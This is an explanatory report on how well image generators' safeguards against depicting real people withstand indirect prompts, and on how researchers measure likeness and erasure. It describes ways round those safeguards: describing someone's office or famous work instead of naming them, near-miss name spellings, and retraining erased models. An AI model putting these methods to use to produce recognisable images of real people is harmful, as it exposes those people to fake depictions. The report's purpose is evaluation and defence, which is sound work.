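# How well identity restrictions in image generators withstand indirect prompting

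## How can an image generator be stopped from depicting a real person?

A text-to-image generator turns a written request into a picture. Widely used generators learned from huge collections of captioned pictures, many of them from the web. Those collections include many photographs of well-known people, so the generators can produce convincing pictures of them in scenes that never happened. Companies and researchers have tried to prevent this by refusing requests that contain certain names, checking the finished picture for a known face, and altering the trained model so that a name no longer produces that person's face. In this report, an identity restriction is any measure meant to stop a generator from producing a recognisable picture of a specific real person.

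Many of these measures rely on the person's name, but a generator often does not need it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, asked DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 generator, for an iron lattice tower in France that stands for the romance of Paris. The request did not name the Eiffel Tower, but the picture showed it. On the landmark descriptions in their test set, ImplicitBench, six generators of that period drew the right landmark roughly 80 to 92 percent of the time. Similarly, a user may be able to get a picture of a real person by describing their office, a famous work or a distinctive look, and a rule that only blocks names would not catch the request.

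A direct prompt is a text request that names the person. An indirect prompt omits the name and points to the person by description or association. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sony AI, uses the same terms, but its indirect prompts describe only how someone looks, while those written by Yang and colleagues rely on what someone is known for. A detailed description of a face could in principle produce a likeness feature by feature, as with a police sketch, but a description with no facial detail can work only if the model has learned which person's face matches it. An indirect prompt doesn't have to be an attack, and Hoag and colleagues also include users who innocently describe a character or a celebrity's look and get recognisable material back.

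### From words to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it little by little. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe its standard form. Take a training picture $x_0$, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mix in noise:

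$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size as the picture, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used a thousand steps, and on their schedule the original picture enters the final mixture with a weight of about 0.006, which is to say that hardly anything of it remains. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to estimate the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make the average squared error small:

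$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training pictures, steps and draws of noise.

To generate, the program draws pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards, one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-k_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t z,\qquad k_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The value $\alpha_t$ applies only to step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ through $\alpha_t$. The number $k_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise to remove, $z$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of that to add. Each step estimates the noise, removes some of it and, except in the last step, adds a little back. The program never looks up a stored photograph, but subtracting the estimated noise gives an estimate of the picture underneath, and whatever the network has learned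 about a particular face shows up in that estimate.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that lets a text prompt guide image generation. It is the basis of Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in much of the research on identity restrictions. To save computation, an encoder first compresses each picture into a smaller array $z$, called the latent, and a decoder later turns a latent back into a picture. Noise is added to and removed from latents instead of pictures, so $z_t$ replaces $x_t$.

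A text encoder, $\tau_\theta$, splits the request, $y$, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a fixed list of numbers for each. It then adjusts these numbers using information from other tokens, so "tower" gets different numbers after "iron lattice" than after "water". The result, $\tau_\theta(y)$, is a table with one row of numbers per token. An embedding is a list of numbers like this that a model uses to represent a word or phrase.

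The embeddings influence the picture through cross-attention, a calculation that the denoising network repeats in many of its layers:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau_\theta(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau_\theta(y)$$

The table $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's internal representation of the noisy latent, with one row for each region of the picture. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices learned in training, and $d$ is the length of the rows in $Q$ and $K$. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every region against every token. The softmax function turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the region receives the weighted average of the rows of $V$. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the output as combinations of text embeddings, weighted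 by how well they match the image features. The prompt therefore influences the picture through $W_K$ and $W_V$, and some methods for erasing a person rewrite those matrices.

With text included, the training loss becomes

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\|^2\right]$$

where $y$ is now the caption that came with the training picture.

One more ingredient makes generators follow their prompts closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blanked out the condition (for a text-to-image model, the caption) on a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learned to estimate noise both with and without it. At every step of generation the program makes both estimates and combines them. Writing $c$ for the encoded caption and $\varnothing$ for an empty one, the form usual in text-to-image work,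 as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), is

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Ho and Salimans write the same thing as $(1+w)$ times the captioned estimate minus $w$ times the uncaptioned one, with $s=1+w$. The bracket is the change the caption makes to the estimate. At $s=1$ the program uses the captioned estimate as it is, and larger values exaggerate the caption's effect, which makes individual pictures better and the whole set less varied. If a description tilts the estimate only slightly towards one person's face, guidance should magnify the tilt. Anyone who wants to prevent a likeness can also subtract the direction that belongs to an unwanted name, just as guidance adds the direction of the prompt.

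Newer generators keep the same overall design but change its components. In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy latent should move, and each step adds that velocity times the length of the step. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats flow matching and diffusion as one process, in which the program repeatedly applies a learned update to its previous result. Text handling has changed more. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator whose text encoder is a full vision-language model and whose denoiser processes text and image tokens jointly instead of bringing text in through a separate mechanism. *SeFi-Image* (2026) also uses a language model as its encoder, partly because it handles long prompts and rare concepts well. Such an encoder is trained on a great deal of text about the world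 before it is trained on images, so it can reasonably be expected to be better at working out whom a description means. Yang and colleagues guessed the same when they attributed DALL-E 3's high overall score in their test to its link with the language model GPT-4.

### Why famous faces come out and private ones rarely do

Names have no special role in the training loss. A caption matters in training only insofar as it helps the model predict the noise, and any word that regularly appears with a particular face helps a little. If thousands of captions put a politician's name next to an office, a country and a party, the name will become the strongest cue because it seldom appears with anyone else's face. The office and the country will also become cues, and together they may be enough to produce the politician's face. Similarly, "iron", "lattice" and "Paris" have appeared with pictures of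 the Eiffel Tower so often that its name adds little.

No such captions exist for most people. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) note that a model trained on varied pictures of many people tends to produce average, indistinct faces, and that a person becomes recognisable only when the training data includes enough pictures of them. Public figures are recognisable because public datasets contain many labelled photographs of them. Yang and colleagues likewise found that generators more often reproduced people who had more search-engine results.

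In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training photographs of a person Stable Diffusion needs to imitate their likeness. They studied three versions of the model, whose training data are public, and searched the captions for the names of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. They then used face recognition to discard photographs that did not show the named person, because on average only 60 percent of the pictures whose captions mentioned a subject contained it. Next they generated a thousand pictures per person, scored their likeness to the real photographs, ordered the people by number of training photographs, and looked for the number at which the scores jumped. For the two versions trained on 2.3 billion English-captioned pictures, this was 234 photographs for politicians and 364 for celebrities, and even 364 is only about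 one picture in six million. For the third version, trained on a larger collection, it was 369 for politicians and 527 for celebrities.

The researchers attribute the gap between the two groups to the kind of photograph. Among people with fewer than a thousand pictures, politicians had about twice as many that showed them alone as celebrities did. One celebrity had 706 photographs in the data, but only six showed her alone, and the model reproduced her poorly. When several people share a picture, the caption does little to indicate which face belongs to which name.

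Another exception in the same study is relevant to name-based restrictions. An actress had only 172 photographs under one spelling of her name, yet the model depicted her far more recognisably than others with so few. Another 12,177 photographs of her were under a spelling that differs by one letter, and the text encoder gave the two spellings almost the same embedding. So the model had in effect linked her face to a range of similar embeddings, which could include those of spellings missing from a list of forbidden names.

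The exact thresholds deserve some caution because Verma and colleagues compared different people within finished models. Training a new model for each possible number of photographs would have been too expensive. They also assumed that the model learns equally from every photograph of a person, which their own observations about group pictures call into doubt, and they make no claim about other generators. Still, fifteen human raters agreed with the estimated threshold in 82.5 percent of cases, and a threshold in the hundreds of captioned photographs explains why a private person with a handful of pictures online rarely appears. Newer training practices could also strengthen the link between descriptions and faces. The Qwen team writes "knowledge captions", which add background facts that are not visible in the picture. Applied to portraits of public figures, such captions would attach more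 descriptions to the same face.

### Where a restriction can act

There are five places to intervene between the collection of photographs and the picture on a user's screen.

- Developers can filter the training data. At this stage picture and caption are both available, but the filter has to find nearly every photograph of the person, including those whose captions use another name or none. The paper *VisualErase* (2026) calls exhaustive filtering of web-scale collections difficult, and it gives that as the reason why models reproduce recognisable people at all. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, add that a problem discovered after training would mean training again. For its first stage of training, the Qwen team lists eight filters, against duplicates, explicit content and damaged files among other things.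 None of the eight removes particular people.

- They can act on the request. A prompt filter reads the text and blocks it before any picture exists. Prompt rewriting replaces the text with a safer version, usually by means of a language model. In OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from 2023, the company reported using classifiers, lists of blocked terms, and a rewriting step in which ChatGPT removed the names of public figures. All of these work on words alone and have to predict whose face the words will produce.

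- They can change the weights. Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, object or style. The change sits inside the very function that turns text into pictures, so in principle it could hold for every wording. In practice, whoever makes the change must decide beforehand which wordings to train against, and nothing in the altered model compares the result with the person's actual face.

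- They can steer the sampling, the repeated denoising that produces the picture. An extra term in the guidance formula pushes each step away from an unwanted concept and leaves the weights alone. Such a term responds to the half-formed picture as well as to the prompt, but it usually relies on a verbal description of what to avoid.

- They can check the finished image. An output check is the only one of the five that has the generated face in front of it, so the wording of the request need not matter. It can only catch people whom it has some means of recognising, and it has to tell a likeness from a mere resemblance.

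Commercial services use several of these together. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), the chat model may refuse a request. If it doesn't, a separate safety model checks all text and images going into the generator, and then the finished image. OpenAI has since released version 2.6. Hoag and colleagues report, citing Google's guidelines, that Google also has guardrails for celebrities on both the prompt and the image. They use "model" to mean the whole deployed system for services like these, because outsiders can't test its parts separately. A likeness gets through only if no layer stops it. Because any layer can cause a refusal, a refusal is little evidence of what the underlying generator could have drawn.

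### Three opponents

How much a restriction is worth depends on who is trying to get round it, and three kinds of opponent recur in the research.

A user with interface access can send requests to a service and see the results. The user cannot inspect the weights or switch off any restrictions, so all five kinds can block a request. The user can still reword requests, upload pictures where the service accepts them, and keep trying.

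Someone who has the model's weights can run it on a private machine. As Zheng and colleagues stress, this person can leave out prompt filters, output checks and sampling terms because they are extra software, so only the developers' changes to the training data or the weights can still restrict the model's output. Much of the work on concept erasure assumes an opponent who has the weights but leaves them unchanged. Zheng and colleagues let this opponent write any text, including paraphrases and odd phrasings. Pham and colleagues also give the opponent knowledge of the erasure method, example pictures of the erased person, and enough computing power to calculate an embedding that no ordinary phrase would produce. A method can withstand the first opponent and fail against the second, so calling an erasure "robust" means little without saying which opponent it was tested against.

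The last opponent retrains the model's weights. Pham and colleagues call this the trivial approach, since further training on enough photographs brings an erased person back, and Zheng and colleagues exclude it from their tests for the same reason. Retraining also removes the protection that private people get from being absent from the original training data. Bariach and colleagues describe how users can add them with techniques such as DreamBooth and LoRA, which adapt an existing model with a small set of pictures. Successful retraining is weak evidence that the erased model still contained the face, because the opponent supplied the photographs.

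## How do researchers decide that an image shows a particular person?

In every test of an identity restriction, researchers have to decide which of the generated images show the person. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of erasing people by retraining the text encoder, generated 2,750 images for each setting it tested on celebrities. Few teams can have people look at that many images, so researchers usually use software, mostly face verification, a celebrity classifier or a vision-language model. Which method they choose affects what a reported percentage means.

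### Comparing the face with photographs

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. ArcFace, a widely used recogniser from 2019, turns a face into a list of numbers called features. Its training pulls together the features of one person's photographs and pushes apart those of different people. For a generated face with features $f$ and a real photograph with features $g$, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

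$$s(f,g)=\frac{f\cdot g}{\|f\|\,\|g\|}$$

The program records a match when $s$ reaches a threshold the researchers chose beforehand. Yang and colleagues scored the celebrity prompts in ImplicitBench this way, using five real photographs of each person as the gallery, or reference set. The recognition rate is the share of generated images that match the target person.

A low threshold accepts strangers who look similar, while a high one rejects fair likenesses that differ from the photographs in age, angle or make-up. No threshold removes both errors, and the same images can produce quite different recognition rates at different thresholds. Yang and colleagues give neither their threshold nor an error rate, so their percentages are more useful for comparing generators than for estimating how often a viewer would recognise somebody. Recognition rates also don't show near misses, because a face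 just below the threshold counts the same as one that looks nothing like the person.

The gallery can also limit what a match shows. Some of the people in ImplicitBench lived before photography, including Isaac Newton and the eighth-century poet Li Bai, whose real appearance is unknown. Their galleries can only contain artists' pictures, so a match means that the generator has reproduced a conventional portrait.

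### Picking the best name from a list

GIPHY, an online library of animated images, built its Celebrity Detector to label its own popular content and then released it publicly (GIPHY, 2019). Much of the research on erasing celebrities now relies on it. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023), an early paper on concept erasure, describes how the detector works in two stages. One program finds the faces, and another assigns each face a probability for each of 2,306 celebrities. The most probable name is the top-1 label, and an image usually counts as recognised if that label matches the person in the prompt. When an image contained several faces, Heng and Soh considered only the face with the highest probability of being the target.

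GIPHY put the detector's accuracy at 98 percent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported more specifically that the detector had 98 percent precision on a crowd-labelled set of nearly 1,000 celebrities popular on GIPHY, and 96.8 percent accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard face-recognition test. Precision is the share of the detector's answers that are right, so it doesn't show how many faces it missed. Neither test used generated images, so neither covered the distorted faces that some erased models produce.

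GIPHY trained the detector on a fixed list of the people most popular on its site in 2019, so researchers can't use it to score private people or anyone who became famous later. The list can also make erasure look more successful than it is. If erasure changes an actor's face just enough that another listed actor fits slightly better, the detector ranks that other actor first and the image counts as a successful erasure, even if the intended actor is a close second and most viewers would still name him. *SELECT* (2025) guards against this by also reporting how often the target is among the detector's top three and top five names.

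The choice of test subjects also limits the results. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 200 celebrities that several later studies reuse. The detector recognised these people in more than 99 percent of the portraits generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. This makes any drop in recognition easy to see, but the results apply to people whom both the generator and the detector had learned unusually well. Erasing one person might do more damage to other faces that the generator had learned less well, and tests on this set would not show it.

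Recognition rates vary between studies even before any erasure. With the same generator and detector, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Set You Straight* a rate of 93.9 percent for the hundred people they meant to retain, while Farashah and colleagues report 89.8 percent for their hundred. Differences in prompts and random noise may explain the gap. An erased model's score is best compared with the base model's score in the same study.

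### Asking a vision-language model

Researchers can ask a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, what an image shows, but how they ask matters. For landmarks and other objects, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4V the name of the target and asked whether the image showed it. They added a manual check because such models sometimes report things that aren't there. Hoag and colleagues withheld both the name and the prompt to avoid biasing the answer, and asked whether the image contained any recognisable character, real person or logo, and if so which. In their main results, they counted any "yes", even if the picture showed someone other than the person described.

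Hoag and colleagues also compared their judge with human labels, which is rare in this research. People marked whether each of 14,809 pictures, some from the web and some generated, contained the intended person, character or logo. The best of the fourteen models tested, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, matched the human label on 67.7 percent of the pictures. That is a modest result, because always answering "no" would have matched on 53.5 percent. The model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 71.3 percent, compared with about 63.5 percent for always answering "yes".

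These figures imply that the model said "yes" to about 86 percent of the pictures that people had marked "yes", but also to nearly half of those they had marked "no". Some of the answers that disagreed with the "no" labels may have been correct, because people checked for one intended target while the model looked for anything recognisable. For example, if a web search for one superhero returned a picture of another, people could mark it "no" and the model could correctly answer "yes". When the model correctly detected a single target, it gave the right name 89.6 percent of the time. All these figures mix celebrities with characters and logos, so accuracy on real faces alone could be better or worse.

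A judge of this kind can only recognise people it has learned about. Hoag and colleagues found recognisable content 1.7 times as often for the more popular half of their list, but they warn that the judge may have inflated this gap by failing to recognise some of the less popular people. They add that its accuracy may also vary with the gender or race of the person shown.

### Lookalikes and human viewers

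Identity restrictions are meant to prevent pictures that people would recognise, so human judgement is the natural standard for these tools. There is little evidence on how well the tools match it. Hoag and colleagues had no human labels for the images in their main test, and they note that agreement between people is hard to establish in ambiguous cases. Verma and colleagues employed fifteen raters, but to check how many training photographs a likeness requires, not to check a recogniser image by image. Li and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues base their recognition rates on the GIPHY detector alone.

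Automatic checks can disagree widely about the same images. Farashah and colleagues ran two nudity checks on images from FLUX.1-dev, an openly released generator. On one set of prompts, a detector of exposed body parts flagged 67.9 percent of the images, while a vision-language model flagged 11.5 percent. In the examples they inspected, the detector had flagged bare shoulders and midriffs on clothed people. No comparable evidence establishes how far two face recognisers would differ on generated celebrities, but a gap that large would be enough to reverse a study's conclusions.

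What counts as a likeness is partly a matter of judgement, so better software would not settle every case. A picture of an invented man who happens to resemble an actor could be identical to an imperfect picture of the actor. Measuring the image can't distinguish the two, though the prompt may show which one the user wanted. Viewers also differ in whom they recognise, so a fan may identify a minor actor in profile where most people see a man with a beard.

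Clothes and setting can also identify someone without the face. A deerstalker hat and a pipe suggest Sherlock Holmes whoever is wearing them. A face recogniser would find nothing to match in such a picture, but Hoag and colleagues instructed their judge to count partial, stylised and altered depictions. This broad standard catches caricatures of real people that ArcFace or the GIPHY detector could miss, but it also includes more chance resemblances. Hoag and colleagues stress that their judgements are not legal findings about similarity.

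### Turning labels into a score

Studies of concept erasure need to show that the erased people have gone and that everybody else is still there. They usually report two recognition rates. $R_e$ is the share of images requested for erased people in which the detector recognises the right person, and it should be low. $R_r$ is the same share for retained people, which should be high, and it is a common measure of retention. Many papers combine them in a harmonic mean:

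$$H=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1-R_e}+\dfrac{1}{R_r}}$$

The formula uses $1-R_e$ so that a higher number is better for both parts. If the detector recognises erased people in 5 percent of images and retained people in 80 percent, the calculation is

$$H=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{0.95}+\dfrac{1}{0.80}}\approx 0.87$$

An ordinary average would be nearly the same here, at 0.875, but the harmonic mean is more useful at the extremes. A model too damaged to draw anyone has $R_e=0$ and $R_r=0$, which gives an ordinary average of 0.5, but its harmonic mean is taken to be zero. The untouched base model would also score low, at about 0.07, based on the rates of 96.5 and 93.9 percent that Li and colleagues report for it.

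A drawback of the formula is that it treats the two kinds of failure as equally bad. A model that still produces erased people in 20 percent of images, and retains 95 percent of the others, also scores 0.87. An artist who wants a versatile tool might prefer that model, but it is worse for the people erased, because it produces them four times as often as the model with 5 percent. Anyone judging an identity restriction therefore needs to see $R_e$ by itself.

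Published scores are also worth recalculating. *Set You Straight* prints the formula without the 2 in the numerator, which would limit every score to 0.5, although most of its reported scores were clearly calculated with the 2. It gives ESD-u, a variant of an early erasure method, a score of 0.46, but the rates printed beside that score, 4.06 and 39.09 percent, give 0.56.

### Images without a face

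If the detector finds no face, it can't recognise anyone, and the image counts towards successful erasure. A method can therefore achieve a low $R_e$ by producing landscapes, textures or damaged figures when given an erased name. To expose this, some studies report the face ratio, the share of images in which the detector finds a face.

Suppose a model generates 100 images for an erased person. Forty contain no face, so the detector could recognise the person only in the other 60. If it does so in six, the recognition rate is 6 percent of all images, or 10 percent of those with a face.

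Correcting for images without a face can reveal differences between methods with similar recognition rates. Li and colleagues report that, when a hundred celebrities are erased, the recognition rate is 4.1 percent for ESD-u and 4.3 percent for the method from *MACE*. However, 47 percent of ESD-u's images contain a face, compared with 98 percent of the other method's. If both measures cover the same images, the person is recognisable in about 8.6 percent of ESD-u's images with a face and 4.4 percent of the other method's.

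The face ratio also depends on how many people a method has to erase. Farashah and colleagues found that when they used UCE, which rewrites cross-attention matrices, to erase up to ten people, more than 98 percent of images still contained a face. Li and colleagues report 72 percent when they used the same method to erase a hundred people.

Whether an image without a face counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the measurement. A picture of a blurred wall poses little risk to the erased person, so the uncorrected 6 percent is the right figure for how often a request produces their likeness. But it is a poor guide to whether the model can still produce the face. The model may simply have stopped drawing people in response to that name, and another prompt that brings a person back into the picture might bring back the likeness too. Dividing by only the number of images with a face can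 also mislead, because those may be the images that the erasure affected least. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two figures by reporting both.

### One image or many tries

Recognition rates describe single images, but a user can press the button again. If every image has an independent chance $p$ of showing the person, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

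If each image independently has a 5 percent chance of showing the person, the chance that at least one of 20 images does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. The user only has to look through the images and keep one that worked.

The calculation assumes that the 5 percent applies equally to every person and prompt, but a published average may hide large differences. Farashah and colleagues tested GLoCE, a method that adds a separate module for each erased person. After it erased ten people, 5.2 percent of images were still recognisable, or 13 of 250, with 25 images per person. The detector might have recognised one or two images of nearly everyone, or 13 of one person and none of the other nine. In the first case, almost anyone would appear after enough tries, while in the second, one person would appear about every other time and the other nine would be fairly safe. For a given average,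 the chance of getting at least one recognisable image in 20 tries is highest when the risk is spread evenly, so an average of 5 percent gives a chance of at most 64 percent.

If none of 250 independent images shows the person, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, someone who generated a hundred images would have about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one likeness.

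Checking more images also makes a false match more likely. If a face verifier wrongly matches one stranger in a hundred, about 18 percent of 20-image batches will contain a false match even when no image resembles the target. A study that counts a person as recovered when any of several images matches therefore needs a stricter matching threshold than one that reports the rate per image.

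## Do refusals and prompt filters stop a person who is described but not named?

A prompt filter that only matches names misses every other cue that training has tied to a face. To see how strong such a cue can be, suppose that a generator reproduced the statistics of its training captions exactly. The chance that a picture made from certain words shows a certain person would then be

$$P(\text{person}\mid\text{words})=\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{person})\,P(\text{person})}{P(\text{words})}$$

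Here $P(\text{words}\mid\text{person})$ is the share of that person's training pictures whose captions contain the words, $P(\text{person})$ is the share of all training pictures that show the person, and $P(\text{words})$ is the share of all captions that contain the words. Two ordinary terms can work almost as well as a name if they rarely appear together except in captions of one subject. If 900 of 1,000 training pictures captioned with both "video game" and "plumber" showed Mario, this idealised generator would draw Mario nine times out of ten. Real generators follow their captions less exactly, but the formula still helps predict which descriptions should work for which people.

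A prompt can produce a picture of a real person without even describing them. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports cases in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 returned pictures of real people when asked for everyday goods such as a printed T-shirt. The researchers traced these people to product photographs in online shops and could identify one by name. The model had apparently learned the shirt and its wearer together. A user who only wanted a shirt could easily assume the wearer was invented.

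Designers of a filter for indirect prompts have to anticipate links like these and decide how probable a likeness must be before the filter refuses. If they set the threshold too low, the filter blocks people who wanted any plumber. *InGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for image generators, addresses this by including lookalikes among its example prompts. One asks for a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles the cartoon character Doraemon but isn't him. When a character has a fixed design, someone can write down which details separate it from a lookalike. That is much harder with faces, because a sentence that fits one actor usually fits thousands of other people too.

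### Fourteen generators, with and without the name

The most detailed evidence on commercial services comes from the Sony AI study published in July 2026. In March of that year, Hoag and colleagues sent the same 1,809 prompts to eleven commercial services and three open-weight generators that they ran themselves. The prompts covered 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, with nine prompts for each. The 46 celebrities, who account for 414 of the prompts, include actors, musicians and entrepreneurs from Western and Asian countries.

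The simplest of the five types of prompt named the subject in a fixed sentence. The second added a description of the subject's appearance, since extra detail is a known way to get prompts past filters. The other three were indirect prompts: descriptions of about 30 words, descriptions of about 60 words, and lists of up to 50 keywords. A small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote all the descriptions and lists, and a program rejected any indirect prompt that contained the subject's name or a known alias.

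Each prompt could lead to a refusal, an image with recognisable content, or an image without any. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a service refused. The occurrence rate is the share of all prompts, including refused ones, that produced content a vision-language model classified as recognisable.

Averaged over all generators and categories, about 50 percent of direct prompts produced something recognisable, compared with 27 to 28 percent of indirect ones. The generators refused 7 to 8 percent of indirect prompts and 12 percent of all prompts, which implies that they refused about 20 percent of direct ones.

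These averages combine very different policies. Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every direct prompt outside the logo category, so they refused nearly every request that named a celebrity. Adding a description did not get these requests accepted. The three open generators refused nothing, and Stability AI's services refused about 1 percent of all prompts. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused at most about 5 percent of celebrity prompts, counting both named and described people.

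The table shows the results for prompts that described a celebrity without naming them. Each percentage is based on 92 prompts, so one percentage point is roughly one prompt.

| Generator | Refused: 30 words | Refused: 60 words | Refused: keywords | Recognisable: 30 words | Recognisable: 60 words | Recognisable: keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
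| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 5% | 7% | 2% | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 39% | 34% | 4% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 12% | 6% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Stable Image Ultra | 2% | 0% | 2% | 8% | 8% | 3% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
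| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 3% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 18% | 39% | 23% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 9% | 7% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Average | 6% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 7% |

Leaving out the name eliminated most refusals. Gen-4 Image went from refusing nearly every celebrity to refusing at most 2 percent, and Nova Canvas to at most 4 percent, as one would expect if these services mainly look for names. Titan Image G2, however, refused 18 percent of the 30-word descriptions and 39 percent of the 60-word ones, which suggests that part of the system responds to meaning and that a longer description gives it more information to use. Hoag and colleagues could not tell which part was responsible, because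 a service returns the same error code whether it blocks the prompt or the finished image.

However, prompts that got past the filter seldom produced a recognisable face. FLUX.1-dev had no filter, yet only 1 to 4 percent of its attempts were recognisable, so filters are unlikely to be the main reason for the low average. A better explanation is that many of the celebrity descriptions were generic, as Hoag and colleagues acknowledge. Words about hair, jaw and build apply to too many people to identify one. The researchers add that some developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or may alter faces in the output. Prompt rewriting, which OpenAI reported using for DALL·E 3, could also lower the occurrence rate without causing a refusal.

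The automatic judge flagged so few images from FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma that it can't often have mistaken an ordinary face for a celebrity's. The 20 percent for Imagen 4 is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, though some of those images may show a different celebrity from the one described.

Several features of the test may have raised the refusal rates. Some services may use language models in their filters, and Hoag and colleagues warn that prompts drafted by a language model could trigger those filters more often than a person's own words. The model that drafted the prompts also received each subject's occupation or franchise, and such details can give a filter extra clues. Nano Banana had no error code for content refusals, so the researchers counted "unknown" errors instead. Its odd pattern of refusing 39 and 34 percent of descriptions but only 4 percent of keyword lists is the least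 trustworthy part of the table.

The researchers' employer has a stake in the subject as well. *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names Sony among the companies whose characters the generators imitate, and Hypebeast's *Sony AI Unveils "Protective AI" to Block Ghibli-Style Copies* reports that Sony AI is developing a tool to prevent such imitations. That stake might encourage the researchers to define recognisable content broadly, but it doesn't explain why the figures for celebrities were so low.

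### Descriptions of what someone is known for

Two years earlier, Yang and colleagues reported much higher rates with a different kind of description. They chose about 30 people from each of ten professions and had GPT-4 write a short description of each person, usually giving a nationality, a profession and some famous achievements. They ran the resulting 300 or so prompts on six generators, with four images per prompt.

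The success rate for politicians was 0.78 with Stable Diffusion XL, 0.72 with the commercial service Midjourney and 0.51 with DALL·E 3. For actors, the rates were 0.64, 0.80 and 0.42. Poets appeared less often, at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.16. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rates for DALL·E 3 and its predecessor to OpenAI's stricter privacy policies. In some of their examples, these two generators drew invented people who matched only parts of the description. DALL·E 3 had the best overall score in the study for landmarks, food and other symbols, so its lower scores on people are unlikely to be due to trouble interpreting descriptions. Its restrictions probably suppressed some likenesses, but it still produced likenesses of about half of the politicians.

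These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and they are not very reliable. Yang and colleagues write that the generators often failed to produce highly accurate images of celebrities, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 0.78 unless the face matcher was lenient. The published table also has two columns for writers and none for directors. All six rates for musicians are 0.25, 0.33 or 0.50, which would be an unlikely coincidence if each rate were based on thirty people with four images per person.

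Even so, the gap between 78 percent in one study and at most 20 percent in the other is too large to come from a lenient matcher alone. The studies used different people and different generators, and nobody has tested descriptions of faces and of careers on the same people. But the most plausible reason for the gap is that, unlike a strong jaw, an office or a famous work can single out one person. If this is right, the low rates in the Sony AI study apply to users who describe a face and are a poor guide to what happens when users describe a career.

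The formula also suggests why fame made a likeness more likely in this test. A famous person has a larger $P(\text{person})$, and the captions on their pictures link their face to more offices, works and events. Yang and colleagues measured fame by the number of search-engine results, which is a rough proxy because it also depends on a person's profession and era. The effect may also arise because GPT-4 writes more telling descriptions of people who appear more in its training data.

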